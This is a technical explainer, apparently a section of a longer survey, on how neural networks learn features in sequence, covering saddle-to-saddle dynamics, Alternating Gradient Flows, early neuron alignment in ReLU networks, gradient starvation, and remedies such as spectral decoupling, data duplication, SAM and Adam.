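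A two-layer linear network computes f(x) = A W x, where W and A are matrices of trainable weights. The correlations between the inputs and the desired outputs form another matrix. Its singular value decomposition splits it into modes, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength called the singular value. The network learns the mode with the largest singular value first. The growth order is 2, as in the linear network with two input types.

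*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) gives the timing in the limit of small initial weights. If each mode starts at a size of order ρ, the network learns mode i at about

log(1/ρ) / (2 σi)

where σi is its singular value. Suppose that ρ is one millionth and the singular values are 4, 2 and 1. The learning times are then about 1.7, 3.5 and 6.9. A mode that starts twice as large as expected is learned only about 5% sooner, so chance rarely changes this order.

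Between these times, the network has learned the strongest modes almost completely and the others hardly at all. It is then near a saddle point of the loss, where the gradient is zero but some changes to the weights would still lower the loss. The next mode grows exponentially, but it is so small for most of this period that the loss barely changes. When the mode becomes large, the loss drops quickly and the network moves to the next saddle. Researchers call this pattern of plateaus and drops saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

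If the inputs are correlated, learning one mode changes what is left to learn, as in the earlier example with two inputs. Kunin and colleagues conjecture that the network next learns the direction in which the inputs correlate most strongly with the remaining error. The conjecture predicted the times and sizes of the steps well in networks they trained on such data. If the conjecture holds, a feature's initial strength may not be enough to predict its place in the sequence.

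Random batches of training data don't seem to disturb this process much. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) model their effect as noise whose size depends on the current weights (*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*). They find that the noise along a mode peaks before the network has fully learned it, but the overall saddle-to-saddle pattern remains. Their exact results assume aligned and balanced weights, but experiments without these assumptions agreed qualitatively.

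### Alternating Gradient Flows

Kunin and colleagues extend this account to two-layer networks with nonlinear neurons. Their method, Alternating Gradient Flows (AGF), predicts the order in which the network learns features by separating neurons into active ones and dormant ones, which are too small to affect the output. All neurons start dormant.

For each dormant neuron, AGF calculates a utility, which is the average over the data of

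(the neuron's output) × (the target minus the network's current output)

A high utility means that the neuron's output matches the error the network still makes. The procedure then repeats two steps:

1. Each dormant neuron turns in the direction that increases its utility, independently of the others. Its size grows at the same time, until one neuron is large enough to become active.
2. The active neurons adjust together until they can't reduce the loss further. This changes the remaining error, and therefore the utility of every dormant neuron.

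The first step corresponds to a plateau in the loss and the second to a drop. The separation works because a small neuron changes direction much faster than it changes size. If s is the size of all its weights together and U its utility at size 1, then

s′ = q U s^(q−1)

This has the same form as the growth law, with the neuron's size in place of its alignment. If the utility U is constant, a neuron that starts at size s becomes active at time ln(1/s) / (2U) when q = 2, and at time (1/s − 1) / (3U) when q = 3. If s is 0.001, doubling it cuts the time by only 10% when q = 2, but by half when q = 3. Doubling U halves the time in both cases.

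In AGF, both strength and initial weights can therefore affect the order in which features are learned, but a growth order of 3 doesn't guarantee that chance decides which comes first. Kunin and colleagues study a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its input. Its attention heads combine information from different positions. For each input direction, a head multiplies a query weight and a key weight specific to that direction by a value weight shared across all directions. The head's overall growth order is 3, but because the value weight is shared, each direction's query and key weights grow as they would at order 2, at a rate that changes with the value weight.

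In the limit of small weights, every dormant head turns towards the strongest direction that no active head has learned, which here is the one along which the inputs vary most. The initial weights mainly determine which head learns it and when. In tensor PCA with p = 3, however, each direction grows separately at order 3, so the initial weights can also determine which direction is learned first. The growth order of the whole neuron may therefore be misleading, and we need the growth law for each feature to know whether random initial weights can change the order in which features are learned.

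### How well AGF predicts training

The evidence for AGF is strongest in diagonal linear networks, where each input's coefficient is the product of two trainable weights. Kunin and colleagues prove that AGF gives the same sequence as gradient flow in the limit of small initial weights. In simulations, the loss curves of AGF and gradient flow moved closer together as the initial weights shrank.

In this case, the network may also drop a feature that was useful early in training. If a coefficient has to change sign after the network has learned other features, it must first return to nearly zero, and its neuron becomes dormant again.

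*Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) finds similar steps with a different method. When the initial weights are small, the loss first plateaus, and then each coefficient becomes active at its own time. There is no clear sequence when the initial weights are large, because all coefficients then share the same transition time.

For the simplified transformer, the loss predicted by AGF closely matched the loss in simulations. AGF also predicts the order in which a network with quadratic activations learns frequencies in modular addition. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) applies the method to a related family of algebraic tasks and describes the same pattern, in which dormant neurons compete to align with informative directions and then become active one at a time.

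AGF works less well on natural images. Kunin and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on part of CIFAR-10 from extremely small initial weights. In narrow networks, the loss fell in steps that AGF tracked closely. In wider networks, many neurons became active in quick succession, the steps merged into a smooth curve, and the predictions were less accurate. The researchers point out that individual features may still appear abruptly when the total loss falls smoothly. AGF has not been proved to match gradient flow in general, and they say it may not.

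*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* finds a similar effect of size in theory. In high dimensions, where many modes have similar singular values, the separate learning steps merge into a continuous progression. The network still learns stronger modes earlier, but at any moment it is partway through learning several.

### When features are learned together or in reverse

The order can sometimes be calculated without training a network. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) considers multi-index models with an information exponent of 2. A single matrix computed from the data contains all the directions, each with a strength λj. A two-layer network learns the directions from strongest to weakest and stays near the saddle for direction j for a time of about log(d)/λj, where d is the input dimension. This extends the rule for linear networks to a nonlinear model, but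 only when the strengths are well separated.

Whether the strongest feature is learned first depends on the optimizer as well as the data. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for weights around which the loss stays low, by calculating each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. *Minor First, Major Last* (2026) studies SAM with a diagonal linear classifier and finds that it amplifies weak features before strong ones. This effect does not involve saddle points, and the classifier uses the logistic loss, whereas most work on saddle-to-saddle dynamics uses the squared error.

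Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, challenge the idea that a network must learn features one at a time. They study networks of any depth with smooth activations that have a non-zero slope at the origin, such as tanh. The length of the first plateau depends on how many layers start with small weights. If that number is r and the weights have size ε, the plateau lasts for a time proportional to

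- 1/Γ for r = 1
- log(1/ε)/Γ for r = 2
- ε^(−(r−2))/Γ for r of at least 3

where Γ measures the correlation between the inputs and the target. Adding layers with ordinary-sized weights changes only the constant. For ε = 0.01, these expressions are 1/Γ, 4.6/Γ and 100/Γ for one, two and three small layers.

The exponents match those of the growth law with r as the growth order. Rawal and DeWeese prove that when the target contains several nonlinear features, a network with a single output leaves the first plateau by learning one combination of them. The target and the correlations between inputs determine each feature's share of this combination. The initial weights don't affect the shares, even when r is at least 3, where the growth law might suggest that chance decides which feature comes first.

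This happens because a smooth activation is almost linear for tiny inputs, so what the network learns at first depends only on the average linear relationship between the inputs and the target, which points in a single direction. In the car example, the early signal would be a mixture of wheels and headlights, with no competition between them. By contrast, the smoothed ReLU in Allen-Zhu and Li's analysis has zero slope at the origin and favors neurons that align with one particular feature. The theorem requires the linear relationship to be non-zero, and it describes only how the weights first move away from small values. The network may separate the features later, but by then its neurons already share a direction determined by the data.

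## How do neurons align in ReLU networks with small initial weights?

Rawal and DeWeese's theorem requires a smooth activation function, so it doesn't cover the ordinary ReLU, which has a corner at zero. A ReLU neuron responds only to examples on one side of a boundary, so two neurons can receive different signals from the same data and turn in different directions. When both layers train from small weights, most of this turning happens before the network's output changes noticeably. Researchers call this stage the early alignment phase.

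### Turning before growing

Take one neuron with weight vector w and outer weight a. Suppose that the loss is half the squared error, averaged over n examples with inputs x_k and labels y_k. While the network's output is close to zero, the error on each example is just its label. Gradient descent with very small steps then gives

w′ = a D(w) and a′ = w · D(w), where

D(w) = (1/n) × (sum of y_k x_k over the examples that activate w)

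An example x_k activates w if w · x_k is positive. With cross-entropy and labels of +1 and −1, D is half as large but has the same direction.

These equations keep a² minus the squared length of w constant. If the two layers start balanced, with |a| equal to the length of w, they stay balanced and a never changes sign. Let r be the length of w, u its direction and s the sign of a. Then

r′ = s (u · D) r

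u′ = s (D − (u · D) u)

The second equation does not contain the length r, so a tiny neuron turns as fast as a large one. A neuron's length grows exponentially, which is growth order 2, and a tiny neuron takes a long time to become large. Suppose D has length 0.5 and a positive neuron (one with a > 0) starts 80 degrees away from it. The neuron takes about 6 units of time to come within 5 degrees of D, and its length grows only 11-fold in that time. Growing from 10^−6 to 1 takes about 28 units, even for a neuron that is aligned from the start.

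A neuron stops turning when D(w) points along w or directly against it. An extremal vector is a non-zero D(w) for which either D or −D activates exactly the same examples as w. These vectors mark the peaks, valleys and other stationary points, over all directions u, of

G(u) = u · D(u) = (1/n) × (sum of y_k σ(u · x_k) over all examples)

Positive neurons move in directions that increase G, and negative neurons move in directions that decrease it. D changes only when an example starts or stops activating the neuron, so each activation pattern has at most one extremal vector. Many patterns have none because D pushes the neuron into a different pattern.

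### Three points in a plane

Consider three inputs of length 1. Two have label +1 and lie at angles of 20 and 50 degrees, and the third has label −1 and lies at 160 degrees. An input activates every neuron whose weight vector is within 90 degrees of it.

| Neuron's angle | Active inputs | Angle of D |
|---|---|---|
| −70° to −40° | 20° | 20° |
| −40° to 70° | 20°, 50° | 35° |
| 70° to 110° | all three | 17° |
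| 110° to 140° | 50°, 160° | 15° |
| 140° to 250° | 160° | −20° |
| 250° to 290° | none | D is zero |

Only the second and fifth rows have extremal vectors. In the second row, D lies within the range of angles that produces it. In the fifth row, −D, at 160 degrees, lies within the range that produces D.

A positive neuron that starts anywhere between −70 and 160 degrees ends at 35 degrees, halfway between the two positive inputs. If it starts between 160 and 250 degrees, it turns away from the negative input until it reaches 250 degrees, where no example activates it. It is then dead and receives no further updates. Negative neurons reach 160 degrees if they start between 35 and 250 degrees, and die otherwise. With random starting directions, 64% of positive neurons and 60% of negative ones survive.

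All surviving positive neurons share a direction here, but they can end up in different directions if the positive inputs are far enough apart. For example, suppose there are only two inputs, at 0 and 110 degrees, both with label +1. A positive neuron that starts between −90 and 20 degrees turns to 0 degrees and responds only to the first input. One that starts between 90 and 200 degrees turns to 110 degrees and responds only to the second. One that starts between 20 and 90 degrees turns to 55 degrees and responds to both.

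The starting direction therefore determines which inputs a neuron responds to, but the length of D determines how fast the neuron grows. This length is 0.57 for the shared direction and 0.50 for the other two. If all neurons start with length 10^−6, those in the shared direction reach length 1 when the others are at 0.17. A neuron that responds to only one input would need about six times the starting length to reach length 1 at the same time.

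### Boursier and Flammarion's theorem

Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018) first described early alignment, in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*. They trained a network of 200 neurons on five points whose values alternated between 1 and 0. From small initial weights, the network usually joined the points with straight lines, while larger weights gave a more arbitrary curve. The bends in the network's function moved to a few shared positions while the loss stayed almost constant. They showed that in the limit of infinitely small initial weights and learning rate, training on a given dataset can produce only finitely many functions, however many neurons the network has.

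That result doesn't say how small the weights must be in practice. Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, prove a version for weights of finite size. Let λ be the initialization scale, with each neuron's weights of order λ/√m. For any ε below 1/3 and small enough λ, they consider the network at time

τ = ε ln(1/λ) / D_max

where D_max is the greatest length of D over all directions. By then, no outer weight has grown by more than a factor of λ^(−2ε), and almost every neuron is either dead or closely aligned with an extremal vector. Positive neurons reach local maxima of G and negative neurons local minima.

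With λ = 10^−6 and ε = 1/4, for example, the outer weights grow at most 1,000-fold and stay below 0.001. The phase lasts about a quarter of the time the fastest-growing neuron needs to reach size 1. The neurons do most of their turning in a time that doesn't depend on λ, and smaller initial weights leave them more time to align precisely.

The required λ depends on the data but not on the width, so the theorem also covers infinitely wide networks. It assumes that each outer weight starts at least as large as the length of its neuron's weight vector. It excludes neurons that initially point almost exactly against the push from D, because these can turn arbitrarily slowly. G must also have no saddle points, because neurons can stay near them for a long time. Data in a plane always meet this condition, but more complex data may not.

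### How quickly do neurons align?

Min, Mallada and Vidal (2024), in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization*, bound the alignment time for well-separated classes. Any two inputs with the same label must have a positive inner product, and any two with different labels a negative one. Let μ be the smallest absolute cosine of the angle between any two inputs. It is 0.34 in the three-point example. Every neuron then responds to exactly the examples of one class, or is dead, after a time of at most order

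log n / √μ

The logarithm comes from counting changes in the activation pattern. A positive neuron can only gain positive examples and lose negative ones, so its pattern changes at most n times. While k examples activate it, it waits at most about 1/(k√μ) for the next change. Adding 1/k over the possible values of k gives a sum that grows like log n. (The loss here is a sum over the examples instead of an average, which makes everything happen n times faster.)

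A positive neuron is certain to survive if it initially responds to at least one positive example, and the probability of this is at least one half. With ten positive neurons, the probability that at least one survives is therefore at least 99.9%. If each class has a surviving neuron, the loss then falls to zero.

The proof requires extremely small initial weights. Up to unspecified constants, they can be no larger than e^(−n log n / √μ) divided by the square root of the width. For n = 100 examples and μ = 0.25, the exponential is about 10^−400, which is too small for standard computer arithmetic. In practice, neurons can align with much larger initial weights. Min and colleagues trained 50 neurons with initial weights of about 10^−6 to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They first subtracted the average image so that the data roughly met their condition. The neurons were well aligned after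 about 2,000 steps, and the loss began to fall substantially after about 3,000.

### When alignment prevents fitting

Boursier and Flammarion describe early alignment as a two-edged sword. It makes the network simpler. If thousands of neurons point in only two directions, the network computes much the same function as one with two neurons, which may help it predict new data well. But the network may also lose directions it needs to fit its training data.

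They prove that this happens for a family of datasets with three points. One member has inputs (−0.95, 1), (0, 1) and (0.95, 1), with labels 1, 0.1 and 1. The constant second coordinate lets each neuron learn an offset. Two neurons are enough to fit these data exactly:

f(x) = σ(x + 0.05) + σ(−x + 0.05)

where x is the first coordinate. All three inputs have positive inner products with each other, however, and all the labels are positive. The only extremal vector is therefore their weighted average,

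D = (1/3) [(−0.95, 1) + 0.1 (0, 1) + (0.95, 1)] = (0, 0.7)

Every positive neuron that responds to at least one input turns towards this vector. These neurons then act like a single neuron, whose best fit is the least-squares solution, which predicts 0.7 for every input. The remaining errors (label minus prediction) are 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3.

A positive neuron pointing along (1, 0) would respond only to the third input and could reduce the loss, but none is left near that direction, and the dead neurons don't move. Negative neurons can't reduce the loss either, because their response to the middle input would have to exceed their average response to the other two. This is impossible because the middle input is the midpoint of the other two and the ReLU is convex.

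Boursier and Flammarion prove that training never gets past this solution if λ is below a threshold that doesn't depend on the network's width. This is compatible with earlier proofs that very wide networks reach zero training loss, because those proofs assume either a smooth activation or infinite data, which preserves neurons in every direction throughout training.

The network can avoid this failure if its initial weights are unbalanced, with some outer weights smaller than the lengths of their neurons' input weight vectors. Those outer weights can change sign during alignment, and the network then fits this dataset. Leaky ReLUs, which have a small slope for negative inputs, also avoid the problem in very wide networks because some neurons turn too slowly to lose their original directions. However, Boursier and Flammarion found a larger example in which training got stuck even with unbalanced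 initial weights. The network ended up equivalent to one with five neurons, although fitting the data needed eight. They expect similar failures in classification but have not proved any.

### More data can mean a simpler predictor

*Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2025), by the same two researchers, describes a case where failing to fit the training data is useful. The labels are a linear function of d-dimensional inputs plus random noise. A wide network can fit the noise exactly, but it then predicts worse on new data.

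D is an average over n examples, so it approaches its expected value as n grows. The gap shrinks roughly like √(d log n / n) for all neuron directions at once. With enough data, only two extremal vectors remain, each close to one of two opposite directions determined by the true linear function. The network then converges to almost the same predictor as ordinary least squares. The proof needs n to be at least of order d³ log d and makes restrictive assumptions about the inputs and initial weights, but it holds for networks of any width.

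The researchers call the amount of data at which fitting stops the optimization threshold. In experiments with five-dimensional inputs and 10,000 neurons, the threshold was about 3,000 examples. With 500 examples, the network fitted the noise, and 69% of its neurons were more than about 26 degrees from the least-squares line. With 5,000 examples, 91% were within about 26 degrees of the line, and the error on new data was close to that of least squares. The random inputs and initial weights did not satisfy all of the theorem's assumptions, so the effect holds somewhat more generally than the theorem proves.

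Early alignment may not be the only reason the network fails to fit the training data exactly. Other researchers have argued that solutions that fit the noise are unstable when gradient steps are large. But Boursier and Flammarion still found no exact fit with a very small learning rate, which suggests that step size isn't the whole explanation.

### Does initial alignment decide which feature is learned?

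For ReLU networks with few extremal vectors, the initial weights mostly decide which neurons serve a feature and have much less influence on whether the network learns it. An example is the car images from Allen-Zhu and Li's thought experiment, with wheels and headlights equally large. We assume that each neuron receives the whole image at once and that only car images contain these features.

Any positive neuron that responds to a car image then turns towards the only extremal vector, which lies halfway between the wheel and headlight directions. If the wheel feature is twice as large as the headlight feature, the extremal vector has twice as much of the wheel direction. The neuron therefore learns both features together, in the same proportions for every seed.

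If the features occupy separate patches, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's model, the initial weights matter more. A positive neuron with positive alignments to both features turns towards the mixture. One with a positive alignment only to wheels becomes a wheel detector, because headlight patches never activate it. However, only the signs of the initial alignments matter here, not their sizes. Each positive neuron has a 50% chance of responding to wheels, so even a fairly narrow network almost always has some that do.

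The activation function therefore accounts for much of the difference from Allen-Zhu and Li's result. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) compares two activations on data where each class consists of several subclasses. ReLU neurons tend to learn only the average direction of a class, while neurons with a polynomial version of the ReLU tend to learn the centres of individual subclasses. Much smaller deliberate changes to an input can also make the ReLU network misclassify it than are needed for the polynomial network.

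Tsikouras and colleagues test the role of the initial weights more directly, because in their linear task they know both what the network should learn and how each neuron starts. Their inputs follow a symmetric bell curve, so x and −x are equally likely and contribute equally to D. Exactly one of the two activates a given neuron, so the expected D is the same for every starting direction. This explains why, as mentioned earlier, every neuron ends up near one of two directions, even though networks with at least four neurons could fit the task in infinitely many other ways.

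Each neuron's share of the output was predicted from its initial weights in 20 trials at each of three widths (4, 16 and 64 neurons). The correlation between the logarithms of the predicted and actual shares was at least 0.948 at every width.

Orthogonal inputs are a harder test, because the number of extremal vectors then grows exponentially with the number of examples. Turning towards one input doesn't change a neuron's inner product with any other. A positive neuron therefore keeps the positive examples that activate it at the start and never gains new ones. Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026) prove in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* that, in the limit of small initial weights, the neurons become large one at a time. Each fits all its remaining examples and then stops changing, much as Alternating Gradient Flows predicts.

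In this setting, the initial weights decide which examples are learned together and in what order. Whether an example is learned at all depends mostly on width. A random neuron has the right output sign and responds to a given example with probability 1/4, so all m neurons miss it with probability (3/4)^m. With 64 examples and 30 neurons, the chance that the network misses any example is about 1%. The required width grows only like log n, where n is the number of examples, as Town and colleagues also find.

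The conclusion is weakest for narrow networks, where a single dead neuron can leave a feature without a detector. It also fails if the initial weights are large enough to keep neurons in many directions after the alignment phase. In the three-point example that the network can't fit, the useful directions disappear for every seed, so having more neurons or better initial alignment doesn't help.

How neurons align on real data depends heavily on the number of extremal vectors. Studies that follow all of training have mostly used data with one, two or four of them. Boursier and Flammarion conjecture that the number stays small when a small network could generate the labels and there is plenty of data, but this is unproved.

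### Deeper networks

In deeper networks, a neuron's inputs change as the earlier layers train, so D no longer depends on that neuron's direction alone. Kumar and Haupt (2024), in *Early Directional Convergence in Deep Homogeneous Neural Networks for Small Initializations*, instead track the joint direction of all the weights. They prove that the weights stay small early in training while this direction approaches a stationary point of G's counterpart, which measures how well the network's output matches the labels. Their proof requires gradients that change continuously, so it does not cover ordinary ReLUs.

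*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes the same phase for networks whose output grows as the L-th power of the size of their weights. When L is above 2 and the initial weights have size δ, the phase lasts on the order of 1/δ^(L−2), the same form as the growth law at order L. The weights may shrink almost to zero instead of aligning.

*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) studies the directions in which training can leave the region of very small weights. In the fastest of these directions, a single singular value dominates the weight matrix of each deeper layer. In layer ℓ, the largest singular value is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other, which is a factor of at least 2 at layer 16. This suggests that deep networks also start with a simple representation, but it doesn't establish which of several sufficient features that representation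 contains, or whether a different seed would change it.

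## Why does the losing feature often stay unlearned?

The early phase of training decides which feature becomes large first. Under the growth law, the other feature should become large later if its training signal stays at its original level. But with the cross-entropy loss, that signal collapses once the network can use the winning feature to classify the images correctly.

### How the signal disappears

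Let the margin M be the lead of the correct class's score over the other class's. With two classes, the factor that scales an image's gradient is

1 − p = 1 / (1 + e^M)

It falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.007 at a margin of 5, as in the earlier example.

Training longer helps very little. If the wheel margin grows at the rate 1 − p, it takes about 150 units of time to reach 5 and another 22,000 to reach 10. Headlights receive the same total signal in both periods, because the same signal also enlarges the wheel margin, which grows by 5 in each.

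When the growth order is 3 or more, the follower can take longer to grow than any training run could last, even though the gradient never reaches zero. In the earlier example with q = 4, two features were equally strong and one had a 10% lead. The leader became large at about time 4,130, and the follower would do so at time 5,000 if the signal stayed constant, so it needs another 870 units of time at the original rate. If every image shows both features and the leader's margin grows by about one for each of those units, the margin must reach roughly 870 before the follower becomes large, which takes more than 10^370 units of time. Even with a lead of 1%, the wait exceeds 10^40 units.

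If the growth order is 2 and the features are equally strong, the follower is already almost as large as the leader when the signal collapses, so it loses little.

### A frequent feature and a rare one

The first analysis of gradient starvation, in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, concerns features that differ in frequency. Every example of one class contains a common feature, a fraction λ of them also contain a rare one, and the other class contains neither. A small ReLU network trains until it gives every example of the class a probability of at least 1 − δ. An example that contains only the rare feature then has a margin of at most

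λ × ln((1 − δ) / δ)

With λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, the common feature alone gives a margin of 9.2. The rare one gives at most 0.92, or a probability of 72%. If the rare feature had the same number of examples to itself, it would reach a margin of about 6.9 in the same time, or a probability of 99.9%. Most of the gap therefore comes from sharing examples with the common feature rather than from rarity itself.

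The main proof assumes that the common feature also starts ahead by a factor of at least 1/λ, which rules out a lucky start for the rare feature. An appendix relaxes some of the assumptions.

The researchers also trained a deep network on photographs of dogs and cats after brightening every dog picture and darkening every cat picture. The network correctly classified every training image and every test image altered the same way. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was 43.2%, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers attribute this to brightness being the most frequent feature. But brightness also affects every pixel, so the experiment can't separate the effect of frequency from that of size.

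### Two moons

*Gradient Starvation* shows that a small change in the data can stop a network from learning a feature. Its example has two classes of points in a plane, arranged as interlocking crescents. In the first version, no straight line separates the classes, and a ReLU network with 500 hidden neurons learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. In the second version, a slight shift of the points opens a vertical gap of width 0.1 between the classes, and the network learns a nearly straight boundary that ignores the vertical coordinate.

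The curved boundary did not return with longer training, the Adam optimizer, a different architecture or any of three common regularisation methods. The published boundaries are averages over ten runs with different data points and initial weights, so the effect doesn't depend on a single random seed.

The formal theory treats a network in the lazy regime. It defines features as the main directions of variation in the network's gradients, after multiplying each example's gradient by its label of +1 or −1. Each feature j has a singular value s_j, which measures its size across the dataset, and the trained network has a response R_j to it. Feature i starves feature j if increasing the first feature's size lowers the network's final response to the second:

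dR_j / d(s_i²) < 0

The main theorem states that when two features overlap slightly in the examples and s_1 is larger than s_2, feature 1 starves feature 2. The proof assumes cross-entropy loss and weight decay, a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. At the optimum, R_j equals s_j²/λ times a weighted sum of the examples' remaining errors, 1 − p. A larger s_1 reduces those errors, which makes R_2 smaller.

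The effect is moderate in the researchers' toy case, which has two examples and s_2 = 2. With λ = 0.1, raising s_1 from 2 to 6 increases R_1 from 3.7 to 6.2 and lowers R_2 from 0.53 to 0.36. Feature 2 loses about a third of its response, so starvation in this formal sense doesn't mean the network fails to learn a feature.

These features also differ from wheels and headlights, which the analysis would count as one direction if they always appeared together at fixed sizes. The theorem therefore describes partly overlapping features, and the shared factor 1 − p still better explains why a fully redundant feature often stays unlearned.

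### A penalty on confident outputs

To reduce starvation, the researchers propose spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's outputs. For each example, the loss becomes

ln(1 + e^(−M)) + (λ/2) M²

where M is the output multiplied by the label. With λ = 0.01, this is lowest at a margin of 3.4. Ordinary cross-entropy always rewards a larger margin, so a network can keep lowering its loss by relying more on a feature it already uses. The penalty makes that costly and pulls every example towards the same margin. In the two-moons data, an equal margin for all points requires a curved boundary, and the network learned one.

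The penalty can't help if wheels and headlights have fixed sizes and always appear together, because wheels alone can then give every image the ideal margin, leaving no gradient for learning headlights. It can help only if the stronger feature is weak, absent or misleading in some examples.

The table gives the measured accuracies.

| Test | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
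| CIFAR-10, normal images | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial images | 30.1% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial images | 14.3% | 24.9% |
| Coloured digits, colours mostly reversed | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| CelebA hair colour, average | 94.6% | 91.6% |
| CelebA hair colour, worst group | 40.4% | 83.2% |

In the coloured-digit task, colour predicts the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. The penalised network still learned the colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only misleading colours, both networks scored 9.4%. But the penalised network was less confident in its colour-based answers, so the digit's shape could outweigh the colour.

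In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, blond men make up only 0.85% of the training set. For this dataset, the researchers used a version of the penalty with four adjustable constants and chose the values that gave the best worst-group accuracy. For the coloured digits, they tuned the method using the test environment, as they did for the methods they compared it with. They acknowledge that this isn't possible in general. The results show that an output penalty can change which features a network uses, but they probably overstate how well it would work when nobody knows which feature is misleading.

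### Delayed, unlearned or unused

How long the losing feature takes to be learned depends heavily on how many examples can't be classified without it. In the car example, once wheels give a margin of 5, the 80% of images with both features add almost nothing to the training signal for headlights, while the 10% with only headlights still contribute with a factor of 0.5. Headlights therefore keep about 12% of their original signal. With that much signal, the follower in the calculation with a 10% lead would need about 7,000 more units of time instead of 10^370.

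That assumes the network doesn't memorise the headlight-only images first, which would also remove their training signal. Memorised noise grows from the gradient of a single image, whereas the headlight feature grows from the gradients of all these images, so having more of them makes the network more likely to learn the feature. In Allen-Zhu and Li's analysis there are too few, and the network memorises them instead.

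The choice of loss also matters. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − M), has a constant gradient with respect to the margin M until M reaches 1, and zero gradient after that. Once every example reaches that margin, any feature that is still small stays small. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* shows that outputs grow exponentially under this loss until they reach the target, so the second feature may have little time to grow.

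For the squared error, the signal is proportional to the remaining error. *Gradient Starvation* conjectures that this loss avoids starvation. That is plausible for features that vary separately, such as the two inputs of the linear network discussed earlier, where the network still learned the second, only later. But if one feature already produces the target output on every example, the squared error also leaves no signal for the other.

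In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, at a position that identified the digit. A convolutional network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a random batch of examples at each step, relied on the digit's shape for a long time before it also began to use the pixel. Its accuracy on images without the pixel then fell. If training had stopped earlier, the network would have made little use of the pixel.

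A network can also represent a feature without using it to make predictions. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used images with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. The vehicle always matched the label, and the digit matched it in 95% of training images. A network trained with SGD had an accuracy of only 0.8% on the worst group of test images. Retraining just its last layer on data in which the digit was uninformative raised this to 71.0%, so the earlier layers already contained a good deal of information about the vehicle. Some of that information may come from detectors that were useful before training. Measuring how much the network had learned would require a comparison with an untrained one.

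### Changing the data

If too few examples need the weaker feature, the obvious remedy is to add more. In *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization* (2024), Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues do this without labelling the features. They train a network briefly and use its outputs to divide each class into two clusters. They then duplicate the cluster with the higher loss and restart training from the original weights. This improved accuracy on ordinary test images for several image networks and optimizers.

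The theory uses a cubic activation, so q = 3. One feature appears in every example and a larger one in a fraction α. If α is 0.8 and the duplicated cluster is exactly the 20% of examples without the larger feature, duplication raises their share of the data from 20% to 33%. The larger feature's strength relative to the other falls by only a sixth. So duplication probably helps more by preserving a training signal after the network learns the larger feature than by changing which feature it learns first.

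Nguyen and colleagues prove that gradient descent learns the stronger of two features first and leaves the other's alignment near its initial value. The theorem as stated requires only that one feature be stronger. But at growth order 3, a slightly weaker feature can still be learned first if its initial alignment is better, so the conclusion presumably needs a clear gap in strength.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

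SAM calculates gradients at shifted weights, where the loss is higher, so it partly restores the signal from examples the network already classifies well. If the shift lowers every margin by 2, the factor 1 − p rises from 0.007 to 0.047 for an example with margin 5, but only from 0.50 to 0.88 for an example with margin 0. The margin-0 example then has 19 times the weight of the margin-5 example in the gradient, down from 75 times.

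In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) identify this reweighting and a second effect, in which SAM slows the learning of features that the network already represents well. They ran experiments on four image datasets, each with an easy and a hard feature. To measure how well a network had learned a feature, they trained a linear classifier on the network's internal representation, using data in which the two features were uncorrelated. The table shows the errors of these classifiers.

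| Dataset | Easy feature, SGD | Easy feature, SAM | Hard feature, SGD | Hard feature, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 10.9% | 8.7% | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Waterbirds | 11.7% | 7.8% | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-MNIST | 0.1% | 0.1% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| FMNIST-MNIST | 5.8% | 0.3% | 11.6% | 10.5% |

SAM lowered the error for the hard feature on all four datasets, although the improvements on Waterbirds and FMNIST-MNIST are small compared with the variation between runs. It was less reliable at balancing the easy and hard features in the representations, narrowing the gap on CelebA and CIFAR-MNIST but widening it on the other two.

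Nguyen and colleagues prove that, from the same initial weights, SAM keeps the alignments with the two features closer together than gradient descent does. But they also prove that SAM still learns only the stronger feature early in training, while the alignment with the other stays near its initial value.

### Does Adam learn weaker features?

Adam divides each weight's average recent gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. If all gradients shrink 75-fold and stay small, the updates eventually return to their former size, so in principle Adam shortens the long waits calculated above. But it doesn't restore the balance between examples, because those with small margins still dominate each gradient.

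Vasudeva and colleagues prove a different advantage of Adam, which they simplify to an update that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. They train a two-layer ReLU network on clusters of points in a plane. One class has a single cluster on the left, and the other has two on the right, one above the horizontal axis and one below. Under gradient descent, every neuron turns towards the horizontal axis, which gives a straight boundary. With sign updates, the neurons that support the right-hand class turn diagonally up or down, depending on whether their initial weights point up or down, and the boundary bends.

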